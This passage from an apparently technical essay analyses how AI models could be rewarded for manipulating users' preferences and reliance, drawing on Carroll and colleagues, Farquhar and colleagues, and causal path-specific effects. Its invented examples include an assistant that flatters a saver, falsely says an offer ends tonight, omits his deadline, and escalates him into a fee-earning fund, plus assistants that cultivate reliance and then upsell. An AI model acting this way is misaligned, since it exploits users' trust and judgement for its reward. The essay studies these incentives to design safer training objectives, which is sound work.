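The third approach is to ask whether the user would approve of the influence. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, applies this standard to reliance. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, unless they have said they want to improve. Under this standard, the same answer can therefore be acceptable for one user but not for another, which a fixed split of the user's state does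 not allow.

People can care about how their preferences change as well as what they end up preferring. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls these wishes "preference-change preferences". A saver might be happy to become more comfortable with risk by studying past returns, but object to reaching the same attitude through flattery.

The difficulty is that influence can also change what the user endorses. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. At each step, an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob normally rates seeing conspiracy theories at −100 and the system doing nothing at 10. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates seeing them at 100 and the system doing nothing at −100.

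Suppose the system's reward at each step is whatever score Bob gives at the time. Over five steps, doing nothing gives a total of 50, while showing him conspiracy theories gives −100 + 4 × 100 = 300. Influencing him gives the higher total whenever there are at least three steps. By the end he is satisfied with the system, although his original self would have been appalled.

In Carroll and colleagues' model, a person's cognitive state θ includes their beliefs, emotions and preferences, and determines a reward function R_θ that scores each of the system's actions. Those actions can change the person's cognitive state, and with it the reward function, so a developer has to choose which reward functions to use to evaluate the system in training. Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices, each amounting to a different notion of alignment.

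| Notion | Whose preferences judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at that moment | Rewards making users easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can lock in views the user would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had without the system | Still allows some harmful influence |
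| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at that moment, but the system must leave the course of the user's preferences unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user's at that moment, counting only the next step | Still rewards influence that pays off immediately, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
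| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the user could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

A thumbs-up at the end of a session is close to a final reward, since the user gives it after all the assistant's influence has taken place. A rating based on what the user would endorse on reflection is closer to a privileged reward. The developer has to decide what this reflection would involve, and cannot collect ratings from a perfectly informed and impartial version of the user.

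Natural shifts reward is the notion closest to a path-specific objective, and Carroll and colleagues list the method of Farquhar's team as an example of it. At each step t, the system's action is scored by

Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | no system) × R_θ(action),

which is the average score over the states the person might have been in at that step without the system. Bob would not have become a conspiracy theorist, so this objective scores every conspiracy theory at −100 and the system does nothing.

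The path-specific objective does worse with Derek, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it, and he would hate the life if he tried it. Without the assistant he would have kept his ambition, so the objective goes on scoring his life as a poet by that ambition, and the optimal policy is to encourage him. Derek becomes a poet and is miserable, at −10 per step by his new standards. The assistant had no incentive to change his preferences, because its score ignored the change, but its score therefore ignored his unhappiness too. Holding the delicate state at its reference value can thus leave a user's regret out of the score.

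ParetoUD is more cautious. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among such policies, the developer picks one that cannot be improved under one set of preferences without scoring worse under another. In Bob's case, any policy that shows him conspiracy theories scores worse than inaction under his original preferences, so inaction is the only option left. This protects Bob, but it would also prevent an assistant from giving advice that even one possible version of the user would reject.

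ParetoUD departs from the default action in only one of the five examples that Carroll and colleagues work through. In that example, Charlie drinks too little water, and his assistant can get him to drink more by making him anxious about dehydration. ParetoUD recommends doing this to a moderate degree, and the researchers could not say whether the result was desirable. Making him anxious is also an appeal to fear, one of the eight manipulative cues, so even a very cautious rule about outcomes can allow a method that a rule about messages would prohibit.

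### A savings plan in five turns

An invented conversation shows how these standards work together. A man has $10,000 to save and may need it in three years for a deposit on a flat. He plans to put 20% in a stock fund and the rest in a savings account. The developer earns a fee on money in the fund and rewards the assistant according to how much the man invests in it.

| Turn | What the assistant does | Effect on the user | Status |
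|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explains that the fund usually earns more than the account, but lost a third of its value in its worst year | He understands the risk | Approved |
| 2 | States the fund's fees correctly | He knows what it costs | Approved |
| 2 | Tells him that only a born investor would have asked about fees | He feels more confident | Unapproved |
| 3 | Warns that inflation will eat into his savings account, without mentioning his three-year deadline | He learns something true and becomes anxious about holding cash | Disputed |
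| 4 | Says, falsely, that the offer ends tonight | He hurries his decision | Unapproved |
| 5 | Offers to review the plan for him every month | He stops keeping track of it himself | Disputed |
| 1 to 5 | Ends each answer by suggesting that he move another 10% of his money into the fund | The fund's share rises from 20% to 70% | Approved at turn 1, unapproved by turn 5 |

The inflation warning is disputed because the three standards give different results. The warning improves the man's understanding, so splitting the user's state would allow at least that part of its effect. Splitting the message would require classifying the warning as either evidence or an appeal to fear. The man would probably be glad to know about inflation, but he might object if he learned that the assistant had left out the deadline, which is the best reason to keep his money in the account.

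Whether to allow the monthly review depends on what he wants. If he would rather not think about his savings, he may, on reflection, endorse this reliance. If he began by saying that he wanted to learn to manage his own money, he probably would not.

The developer must still choose a sensible reward for the approved effects. The fund's worst year is the most useful fact in the conversation, but telling him about it makes him less likely to choose the fund. An assistant rewarded for money in the fund would have an incentive to omit this fact, even if the objective counted only effects through his understanding. The developer would need a different Y, such as whether the plan suits the needs he described.

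The suggestion at the end of the first answer is ordinary advice. He can compare 30% with the 20% he had in mind and easily say no. The fifth suggestion is also a 10-point increase, but it raises the share from 60% to 70%. At 70%, a repeat of the fund's worst year would cost him about $2,300, compared with $670 under his original plan. He has considered each increase separately and has never compared 70% with 20%. His earlier choices may also have affected his later ones. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. His agreement at turn 5 is therefore poor evidence that he would have accepted 70% at the start.

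Kanwal and Tran propose limiting the assistant's influence both per step and in total, measured against a baseline policy. Suppose the baseline would have left the user at 20%, and the developer allows a shift of 10 percentage points per turn and 25 over the session. All five suggestions stay within the per-turn limit, but the third brings the total shift to 30 points, which exceeds the session limit.

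Such a budget limits the amount of influence but not its kind. It would allow a 20-point shift through flattery, but prohibit a 50-point shift in a user who had completely misunderstood the fund and now understood it. If the developer enforced the budget with a penalty, the assistant would again have an incentive to control the user's preferences, as with impact measures.

### The objection that this is a moral choice

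Someone could object that deciding which influence to allow is a moral choice that can't be settled by mathematics. Carroll and colleagues support this objection with a second example that has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can leave her alone, which she rates at 10, or nudge her to exercise, which she rates at −100. If it nudges her, she becomes energised and rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100.

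Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the other system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A formula that uses only the states, actions and scores must treat the two cases alike, so it gets at least one of them wrong by these people's standards. Path-specific objectives do not solve this problem, because the developer has to list the approved paths before anyone can calculate an effect.

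Farquhar and colleagues partly answer this by saying that their method requires a much smaller moral choice. The developer does not have to decide which preferences are right, only that the assistant should not use people's preferences as a means to its reward. A developer with no opinion on how much risk a saver should take can still decide this, and people who disagree about politics could agree that an assistant should not gain reward by changing anyone's political views.

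This reply works well for the saver but less well for Diana. If the developer treats her mood as delicate, the trainer judges every nudge by her preferences when tired and leaves her on the couch. The developer has then favoured those preferences over the ones she has when energised, even without explicitly ranking them.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers have to choose between building very cautious systems and making difficult moral judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are still fairly hopeful, because people generally help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it.

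Developers could leave part of the choice to users. Diana might tell the trainer in the morning that she wants it to nudge her in the evening. Carroll and colleagues' model can represent such a wish only indirectly, and they suggest extending it so that people can rate changes in their own preferences. But if Diana asks the trainer that evening to leave her alone, the developer still has to decide which request the trainer should follow.

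## When one change in the user carries both allowed and disallowed influence

A developer who has decided which routes to approve still has to compute a score for each answer. If an approved route and an unapproved route pass through the same change in the user, even unlimited data may not be enough to determine that score.

### A two-turn example

The numbers in this example are invented. The woman with the broken formula reads the assistant's first answer, which either convinces her that it has found her mistake (W = 1) or doesn't (W = 0). If it convinces her, then in the second turn she finishes the spreadsheet, which is an approved route to reward, and defers to the assistant by accepting its next suggestion unchecked, which is unapproved. Otherwise she does neither. The outcome Y is 1 only if she both finishes and defers.

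The answer convinces her with probability 0.7, and a baseline answer would convince her with probability 0.3. These are also the probabilities that Y is 1, so the total effect on Y is 0.4.

The path-specific objective lets the answer affect whether she finishes, but holds her deference where the baseline would have left it. Computing the score for one user takes three steps:

1. Send her the answer. If W = 1, she finishes.
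2. Take the same user, as she was before she read anything, and send her the baseline instead. If W = 1 this time, she defers.
3. Set Y to 1 if she finishes in step 1 and defers in step 2.

W takes its actual value on one route and its baseline value on the other, so the score is the share of users whom both messages would convince. The probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 do not determine this share. They fit all three of these populations:

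| Kind of user | Opposite reactions | Independent reactions | Nested reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both messages convince her | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Only the answer convinces her | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Only the baseline convinces her | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Neither convinces her | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

If the two reactions are independent, the score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the answer convinces everyone the baseline would convince, the score is 0.30, the maximum, because the baseline convinces only 30% of users. If no user would be convinced by both messages, the score is 0. Other populations can give any value in between.

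An experiment that sends each user one of the two messages at random will give 0.7 and 0.3 in all three populations, however many users take part. Sending both messages to the same user doesn't help either, because she reads the second after the first has affected her.

Subtracting the baseline outcome of 0.3 gives a path-specific effect of −0.30, −0.09 or 0 in the three populations. The rest of the total effect (0.70, 0.49 or 0.40) comes through the unapproved route. The data determine the sum of the two effects, 0.40, but not how to divide it between them.

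This problem arises because Y requires both finishing and deferring. If finishing and deferring each added 0.5 to the reward, the score would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5 in every population. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result of this kind for linear models in which the two routes do not interact. But a product's measure of success may well involve such an interaction, for example if a task counts as complete only when the user accepts the answer.

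### The recanting witness

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable like W a recanting witness, after a witness who changes her story. W is a recanting witness if the diagram contains all of these:

- an approved path from the action to W
- an approved path that continues from W to the outcome
- another path from W to the outcome that is not approved.

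If there is a recanting witness, experiments cannot identify the path-specific effect. Two causal models can predict the same result for every possible experiment, including experiments that set any variable in the diagram directly, and still give different values for the effect. If there is no recanting witness and the variables have no hidden common causes, experiments can identify the effect.

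Their example is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. A researcher might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia is a recanting witness here, because it affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

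The proof uses two small models. Restated in terms of messages, each model has three equally common kinds of user. One message convinces two kinds, and the other convinces one. In the first model no user finds both messages convincing, while in the second a third of users do. Every experiment gives the same results in both models. Avin and colleagues then add an outcome that depends on the user's reactions to both messages. Its probability under the path-specific calculation is 1 in the first model and 5/6 in the second.

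Conversations contain many such variables. In the unrolled three-turn diagram, the first answer affects the user's understanding, S_2. S_2 affects both her later understanding, which is approved, and her later reliance, which is not, so it is a recanting witness. Her reply R_2 is another, because it informs the assistant's next answer but may also change how she sees herself. The first answer has six recanting witnesses in total: S_2, R_2, A_2, S_3, R_3 and A_3. The last answer has none, because it affects S_4 and Z_4 separately and each directly affects the outcome.

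Farquhar and colleagues therefore conclude that experiments cannot identify the effects in their objective beyond a single time step. Even at the last turn, the effects can be identified only if the diagram includes every common cause, and it usually leaves out lasting traits such as a trusting temperament.

### Scores from a simulator

Farquhar and colleagues note that a developer can still compute the effects by adding assumptions, such as independence between counterfactuals, and that a simulated environment allows this. A simulator will always return a number, but that number depends on the assumptions its builder chose.

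Suppose a simulated user starts with a random number u between 0 and 1. Three builders could use it in different ways:

- In the first simulator, the answer convinces her if u is below 0.7 and the baseline does so if u is below 0.3. The score is 0.30.
- The second draws a new u for each message. The score is 0.21.
- In the third, the answer convinces her if u is below 0.7 and the baseline does so if u is above 0.7. The score is 0.

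All three produce the same transcripts in the same proportions, so comparing them with real chat logs will not show which is right. A language model playing the user has the same problem, because the result depends on whether the two runs use the same random numbers and on how the software turns those numbers into words.

The choice also affects what the assistant learns. Let p be the probability that an answer convinces the user. With separate draws, the score is 0.3p, so training favours the most convincing answer available. With a shared draw, every answer that convinces at least 30% of users scores 0.3, so the assistant gains nothing by being more convincing than the baseline. Real users who are convinced also defer, so the assistant trained with separate draws is likely to end up with more deferential users.

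Farquhar and colleagues accept that such estimates may be inaccurate, but argue that their methods remove the control incentive anyway. All three simulators do remove it, since none rewards an answer for increasing deference. The extra deference from separate draws is a side effect of convincing people, so its harm depends on how stable the user's reliance is.

### Repeated treatments and the edge g-formula

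Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients receive repeated treatments. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (Ou, He and Nabi, 2026) gives a general method for this case. In a session, the assistant's answers would be the treatments, and the user's states and replies would be the variables measured between them.

The method compares an active sequence of treatments, such as an explanation at every turn, with a reference sequence, such as a bare fix at every turn. Each treatment has only two possible values. The developer then chooses which proper paths to approve. A path is proper if it does not pass through a later treatment. In the three-turn diagram, 32 of the 96 paths from A_1 to Y are proper.

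The sequence fixes the later answers in advance, so they can't count as effects of the first answer. Farquhar and colleagues' objective, by contrast, lets later answers respond to the user.

The approved paths must also satisfy edge consistency. When a treatment has different values in the two sequences, the proper paths that begin with the same arrow from that treatment to a user variable must be either all approved or all unapproved. The two-turn example breaks this rule because the arrow from the answer to W begins one approved path and one unapproved path.

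With edge consistency, each user variable needs only one value. The average outcome under the path-specific calculation, ψ, is then given by the edge g-formula. With the user variables numbered in order of time, it is

ψ = Σ E[Y | c, m_Y, x] × P(x_1 | c, m_1) × P(x_2 | c, m_2, x_1) × … × P(c).

The terms have these meanings:

- P(c) is the share of users with background c, such as their level of skill, recorded before the session.
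- P(x_1 | c, m_1) is the probability that the first user variable takes the value x_1 for such users after the messages m_1. These are the messages assigned to that variable: the active message if its arrow to the variable begins approved paths, and the reference message otherwise.
- P(x_2 | c, m_2, x_1) is the same for the second variable, which can also depend on the first. Later variables follow the same pattern.
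- E[Y | c, m_Y, x] is the average outcome given the background, all the user variables x and the messages assigned to Y.
- The sum runs over every background and every combination of values of the user variables.

Each term involves only one message history, so a developer can estimate it from real sessions, as long as each assigned history occurs often enough among comparable users.

For example, suppose the answer affects two separate variables instead of W. The user understands the fix with probability 0.7 after the answer and 0.3 after the baseline. She trusts the assistant blindly with probability 0.7 after the answer and 0.3 after the baseline, whether or not she understands the fix. Understanding leads her to finish, blind trust leads her to defer, and Y is 1 if she does both. If only the route through understanding is approved, the formula gives 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

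This is the same number as before, but the calculation now assumes that, among users with the same recorded background, whatever makes someone quick to understand is unrelated to whatever makes her trusting. It no longer depends on whether a user convinced by one message would also be convinced by the other. A developer can partly check the new assumption by looking for a correlation between understanding and trust after a single message. The check is only partial because the calculation combines one variable's reaction to the answer with the other's reaction to the baseline, and no experiment can observe both in the same user.

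The formula makes a similar assumption about each user variable and the outcome. Ou and colleagues add a sensitivity analysis for this assumption, but take the one about pairs of user variables, such as understanding and trust, as given. Their analysis considers what would happen if all the messages and user variables were set to chosen values for everyone, including X = x for one variable X. Among users with the same background and earlier history, the sensitivity function t is the average outcome under these settings for those whose X would have been x anyway, minus the average for those whose X would have been something else. If the assumption about the outcome holds, t is zero. It could be positive if, for instance, easily convinced users also give thumbs-ups more readily. The developer recomputes the effect for several plausible values of t and sees how large t must be to change the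 conclusion. The analysis still requires edge consistency, so it can't be used for an effect that has a recanting witness.

They applied their main method to 2,850 people in the Framingham Heart Study to estimate how much sustained smoking affects blood pressure through body mass index. The effect includes every path that begins with an arrow from smoking to body mass index, even if the path later passes through cholesterol, so it satisfies edge consistency. The estimate was −1.82 mm Hg with simple regression models and −0.65 mm Hg with more flexible machine learning. Both confidence intervals excluded zero, but the estimate depended heavily on the statistical model even without a recanting witness.

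### Alternatives when there is a recanting witness

The original question was how likely the woman would be to finish after this answer, supposing she deferred only if she herself would have deferred after the baseline. A developer who cannot answer it can answer a different question or report a range.

| Approach | Score in the two-turn example | What the score means |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every route through W | 0.70 | The outcome if all the influence of convincing her counts |
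| Exclude every route through W | 0.30 | The outcome if none of that influence counts |
| Bounds | 0 to 0.30 | All the answers to the original question that fit the experiments |
| Interventional effect | 0.21 | The outcome if her deference were a random draw from the baseline's distribution |
| Separable effect | Undefined unless the message can be divided | The outcome if the assistant sent only part of the message |

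Avin and colleagues show that every effect that experiments can identify is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the action. The developer therefore has to approve or exclude influence at its first step. Mittinty and Vansteelandt (2019) also classify paths by their first step in *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models*, which studies how a family's socio-economic status affects a child's mental health through the mother's distress. They count a path as running through distress only if status affects distress directly. If status first affects the child's earlier mental health, which then affects the mother's distress, they group the path with those that bypass distress.

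For an assistant, the corresponding rule would approve every path that begins with a change in understanding and exclude every path that begins with a change in reliance. This rule makes the effect identifiable under the usual assumptions, but it also approves the path A_1 → S_2 → Z_3 → Z_4 → Y, which passes through reliance. By the path test, the assistant can again have a control incentive over reliance. For example, it might choose a true explanation that makes spreadsheets look too difficult for her to manage alone.

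Excluding every route through the witness avoids this. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) holds the witness at its untreated value on every route, and *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) holds it at its treated value. Either way, if the witness is the user's understanding, the assistant gets no credit for teaching her anything.

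Reporting bounds on the score keeps the original question and adds no assumptions. In the example, the upper bound of 0.30 is enough to show that the answer deserves no more credit than the baseline. But bounds may not be enough to choose between two answers. A second answer that convinces 90% of users has a score between 0.20 and 0.30, while the first has a score between 0 and 0.30. Training on the lower bound would favour the second answer, even though the first could be better.

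The developer can narrow the score's range to exactly 0.30 by assuming that the answer convinces everyone whom the baseline would convince. But this assumption may be false, for example if a long explanation loses some users who would have accepted a short one.

**Interventional effects.** *Efficient and flexible causal mediation with time-varying mediators, treatments, and confounders* (Díaz, Williams and Rudolph, 2022) replaces a person's own counterfactual value with a random draw from the values in the population. The paper uses this method to study how much of the difference between two opioid-addiction medicines works through patients' cravings over four weeks. The method requires no assumption about how one person would react to two treatments, but the data must include the common causes of treatment, cravings and outcome.

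In the two-turn example, the developer would draw each user's deference at random from its distribution after the baseline. The draw is unrelated to whether the user finishes, so the score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 by definition. However, the calculation no longer describes real users. If the developer instead draws deference from its distribution after the answer, the result is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, although 70% of users both finish and defer after reading the answer.

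Ou and colleagues mention a more serious objection, which is that an interventional effect can be nonzero even if the treatment affects nobody's outcome through the mediator. Suppose flattery makes half of users defer, but deferring has no effect on their ratings. The other half never defer, but would give a thumbs-up if they did. Flattery therefore changes no ratings through deference. But if the developer draws each user's deference at random from the values for all flattered users, half of the second group will count as deferring, and the share of thumbs-ups will rise by 25 percentage points. Training on this score could reward an assistant for an effect that no user experienced.

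Recanting twins, a newer version of the idea, avoid this fault. They use a random draw for only one of the two copies of the witness, and the resulting effect is zero whenever nobody's outcome changes along the path. *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (2024) compares the two methods on one data set. The path through the mediator accounted for similar shares under both, 80% of the total effect with recanting twins and 68% of the interventional method's own total. But the interventional method's direct effect was much larger than the recanting-twin effects along the remaining paths combined.

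Le and colleagues compared recanting twins with the original path-specific effects in 320 simulated settings where people could react in opposite directions. Depending on the scenario, the two methods ranked the paths differently in 15% to more than half of the settings, and they disagreed about the sign of an effect in 5% to 43%. The signs agree if everyone reacts in the same direction along each path. The methods disagreed more often when the two values of the witness were negatively correlated, a correlation which cannot be estimated from data. The researchers did not base the settings on real applications, so these percentages do not show how often a developer would go wrong. The comparison also ranked paths, whereas training requires ranking answers.

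**Separable effects.** A developer can divide the message into parts that act along different routes, instead of imagining two values of W in one person. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops this approach and proves that it is closely related to nested counterfactuals except when there is a recanting witness. The approach has the advantage that researchers can test its claims in future randomised trials.

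Messages are easier to divide than most medicines. If the first answer contains an explanation and the reassurance "you can leave the rest to me", the developer can send users the explanation, the reassurance, both or neither. If the explanation affects only whether users finish, and the reassurance affects only whether they defer, the developer can reward the explanation alone. In that case, W combined two separate changes, in understanding and in trust, and a diagram that shows them separately has no recanting witness at that point. But if the explanation alone makes users both finish and defer, dividing the message doesn't solve the problem.

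## Choosing the comparison conversation: restarted each turn or fixed at the start

A path-specific objective scores an answer using the value the user's delicate state would have had after a reference answer. Scoring a single answer requires one such value, but scoring a session requires one for every later turn, so the developer has to imagine a second conversation. This baseline conversation can restart at every turn from the user's current state, or it can start once, at her first message, and run alongside the real one. The choice determines whether an assistant can score higher because of reliance that its own earlier answers produced.

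### Three ways to set the delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the delicate state n turns after turn t. Here z̄ is the value filled in, and s_t and z_t are the user's task state and delicate state when the assistant writes A_t.

- A policy baseline draws z̄ from p_π̄(Z_{t+n} | s_t, z_t), the distribution of the delicate state after a trusted reference policy π̄ has written the answers for n turns.
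- A state baseline draws z̄ from p̂(z_{t+n} | s_t, z_t), a rule for how the delicate state usually develops, whatever the policy.
- A fixed state sets z̄ = z_t.

For the policy baseline, the developer simulates n turns of conversation. In each turn, the reference policy writes an answer and a model of the user updates both states. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled option, but it requires a simulator of the whole system. A state baseline requires only knowing how the state tends to change, for example that reliance on any chat tool rises slightly with each turn. A fixed state requires a single measurement and suits states that change little. If the developer instead used the value that actually follows from A_t, this would be ordinary training, which has a control incentive.

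Research on side effects usually takes doing nothing as the reference policy. This makes little sense for an assistant, because a conversation in which one side never replies soon ends. Doing nothing can also be dangerous, as when an AI system is driving a car on a highway and would probably crash (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*). A developer of an assistant could use plain answers without praise or offers as the reference instead, or an earlier model with known effects on users.

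All three formulas start from the current states, so they describe per-turn baselines. Replacing s_t and z_t with the states at the first message, s_1 and z_1, gives the corresponding session baselines. For a user's reliance, the six options are:

| Method | Per-turn baseline | Session baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Her reliance if the reference policy took over now | Her reliance if the reference policy had written every answer since her first message |
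| State | Her current reliance plus the usual drift from now on | Her reliance at the first message plus the usual drift since then |
| Fixed | Her current reliance | Her reliance at the first message |

Farquhar and colleagues hold the delicate state at its current value in their formula, but in their recommendation experiment they hold users' preferences at their starting values.

### The person on the path

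Their barging example, in which a person blocks the short way to an ice cream, shows the effect of restarting the baseline at every step. The agent has three actions:

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, and the episode ends | Reward 1, and the episode ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the episode ends |
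| Barge | Reward 0, and the person falls into the river | Nothing happens |

The path-specific agent takes the long path because a plan to barge and then take the short path scores 0 when the person's position is held at its current value.

After an accidental push, the person's current position is in the river, so the short path scores 10 and the agent takes it. When the agent acted at random 10% of the time, such accidents raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43.

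Farquhar and colleagues also evaluated the agents with a penalty of 11 for barging, to represent what the designers really wanted. The ordinary agent, which barges on purpose, scored −1. The path-specific agent scored 1, and the path-specific agent with random actions scored 0.9. An agent that refused the short path even after an accident would have scored lower still, because it would have incurred the penalty without getting the ice cream.

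Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. A session baseline would remove it, because every calculation would assume the person had stayed on the path. The agent would then take the long way round even if the person had jumped in for a swim.

But the flexible agent also gains 9 points from its own accident. That may be acceptable when the accident is rare and the episode ends one step later. In a conversation, though, even good answers can shift the user a little at every turn, and the shifts can add up.

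### Nine turns of growing reliance

In this invented example, z is the user's reliance on the assistant, which starts at 2. The session lasts nine turns, and at each turn the assistant can do one of three things:

| Message | Reward | Change in z |
|---|---|---|
| Useful answer | 1 | +0.5 |
| Flattery | 0.6 | +2 |
| Upsell (an offer of a paid plan she does not need) | 3 if z is at least 6, otherwise 0 | None |

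Three objectives lead to three different sessions:

| Objective | What the assistant does | Total reward | Final z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | Flatters twice, then upsells seven times | 22.2 | 6 |
| Per-turn baseline, z held at its current value | Gives eight useful answers, then upsells once | 11 | 6 |
| Session baseline, z held at 2 | Gives nine useful answers | 9 | 6.5 |

The ordinary optimiser flatters early to get more reward later. Flattering twice instead of giving useful answers lowers its reward by 0.8, but it raises z to 6, and each of the remaining seven turns then yields 3 instead of 1.

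With the per-turn baseline, the assistant scores every plan at turn 1 as if z stayed at 2. Flattery earns 0.6 and brings no later benefit, an upsell earns nothing, and a useful answer earns 1. The ranking stays the same for the next seven turns. But by turn 9, eight useful answers have raised z to 6, and an upsell earns 3. A developer who inspected the assistant's plan at turn 1 would have seen nine useful answers and no upsell.

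With the session baseline, z is still 2 in the calculation at turn 9, so an upsell still scores nothing.

The per-turn baseline therefore removes planning, but it lets the assistant benefit from drift it caused. In nine turns, this results in only one upsell. In a 20-turn session, the assistant would upsell 12 times and earn 44, which is 80% of the ordinary optimiser's 55.2. In the nine-turn session, its share is 50%. A test of eight turns or fewer would not reveal the problem, because the two baselines produce identical behaviour until the ninth turn.

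Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, finds a similar threshold for an adviser that simply maximises approval. In this model, ε_t is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes according to

ε_{t+1} = (1 − δ)ε_t + η(m_t)(1 − ε_t),

where δ is the rate at which reliance fades and η(m_t) is how strongly the message m_t builds it. In one worked example, the best adviser never cultivates reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does so in sessions of 16. If reliance does not fade, the adviser cultivates it early and then stops, like the ordinary optimiser above. Resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, but it does not recover what the person has already lost.

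The per-turn baseline also depends on flattery earning less immediate reward than a useful answer. Suppose flattery earned 1.1 instead of 0.6. The assistant would then flatter at turns 1 and 2 for the immediate reward, which would raise z to 6, and then upsell seven times. It would earn 23.2 and behave exactly like the ordinary optimiser, without planning to. With the session baseline, it would never upsell, but it would flatter the user nine times and raise her reliance to 20, because neither baseline corrects for a reward that directly favours flattery.

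Holding z fixed can also hide the harms of influence. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that gains clicks with clickbait but loses reward later because users trust it less. A system that plans far enough ahead has a reason to avoid this, and they note that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to reduce clickbait. If trust is part of the delicate state, an assistant trained with either baseline does not account for this later loss when choosing its replies.

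The per-turn baseline works only if the developer trains each answer on its own score. Suppose the developer instead computes each turn's reward from the user's current reliance and trains the assistant to maximise the session total. That total is the ordinary reward, so the assistant will flatter twice and upsell seven times. The session baseline avoids this problem because z stays at 2 whatever the assistant does.

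*MONA* (2025), a method for training agents one step at a time, relies on the same separation between steps. The paper proves that such an agent has a control incentive over the state its action immediately produces, but not over any later state. The per-turn baseline is less restrictive because it still credits an answer for later benefits that come through the task state, such as what the user has learned.

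### The costs of a session baseline

A session baseline that holds z at its starting value ignores every later change in the user, including changes that have nothing to do with the assistant. In one version of Carroll and colleagues' example about Bob, he starts out as a conspiracy theorist. A system that judges everything by his initial preferences will keep showing him conspiracy theories, even if he changes his mind for reasons unrelated to the system. A therapy chatbot could also keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that a client endorsed at the start, even though the client would have come to question them.

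The same thing can happen with reliance. Suppose that halfway through the session, the woman with the spreadsheet reads that the assistant gave a colleague a badly wrong figure, and she stops trusting the assistant. With z held at 2, the objective still credits answers as if she were willing to use them, so the assistant has no reason to start showing its working, which she now needs.

A policy baseline lets the imagined user change, but the imagined conversation drifts away from the real one. If the reference policy had explained the woman's mistake in its first answer, her third message might have been about a chart instead of a second broken formula. To score A_3, the developer must combine her real request with the reliance of an imagined user who might never have made that request. Few real users are like this, so a reward model trained on real conversations has little basis for predicting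 how such a user would respond.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) gives some evidence of how long two versions of a conversation can stay different. The researchers took simulated mental health conversations, found the first chatbot reply that raised serious concern, and continued each conversation twice from that point, once with the original reply and once with a calmer replacement. The chatbot's later messages were less concerning after the calmer reply, and this difference showed no statistically significant sign of fading over the next five turns. The researchers measured the chatbot's messages, not the user's state, and five turns are too few to show that the difference is permanent. But the result suggests that a developer can't count on the two versions converging on their own.

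The problem gets worse over longer periods. Oberman measures a person's loss of control against what they could have achieved without the adviser, and acknowledges that this baseline stays fixed while the person's unaided skill fades from disuse. Someone who has followed turn-by-turn directions for a year may no longer be able to find the way alone, but the baseline still assumes they can.

Farquhar and colleagues make a related criticism of context swapping, an earlier method that moves recommenders between groups of users during training so that a recommender cannot benefit from the changes it causes. They blame the method's poor results in environments with many steps on the comparison groups drifting apart over time. A per-turn baseline instead updates to match the starting point of each new decision.

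A developer could make the comparison coarser, for instance by carrying over only a reliance score from the imagined conversation rather than its wording. Lindner and colleagues discuss this remedy for side-effect penalties, but warn that even coarser features can differ greatly in a very sensitive environment. A score also wouldn't resolve the contradiction in the spreadsheet example, where the woman's request is itself a sign of high reliance.

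### The dispute over inaction baselines

Researchers who design impact measures have argued about which baseline state to measure the agent's impact against, which is a very similar choice. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines.

The first baseline is the starting state. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer who will eat it. Two of the three kinds of penalty tested with this baseline taught the agent to take the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would make the world differ from its starting state.

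The second is the initial inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. This avoids interfering with the customer but creates another problem, called offsetting. Suppose an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off and breaks. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the agent may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

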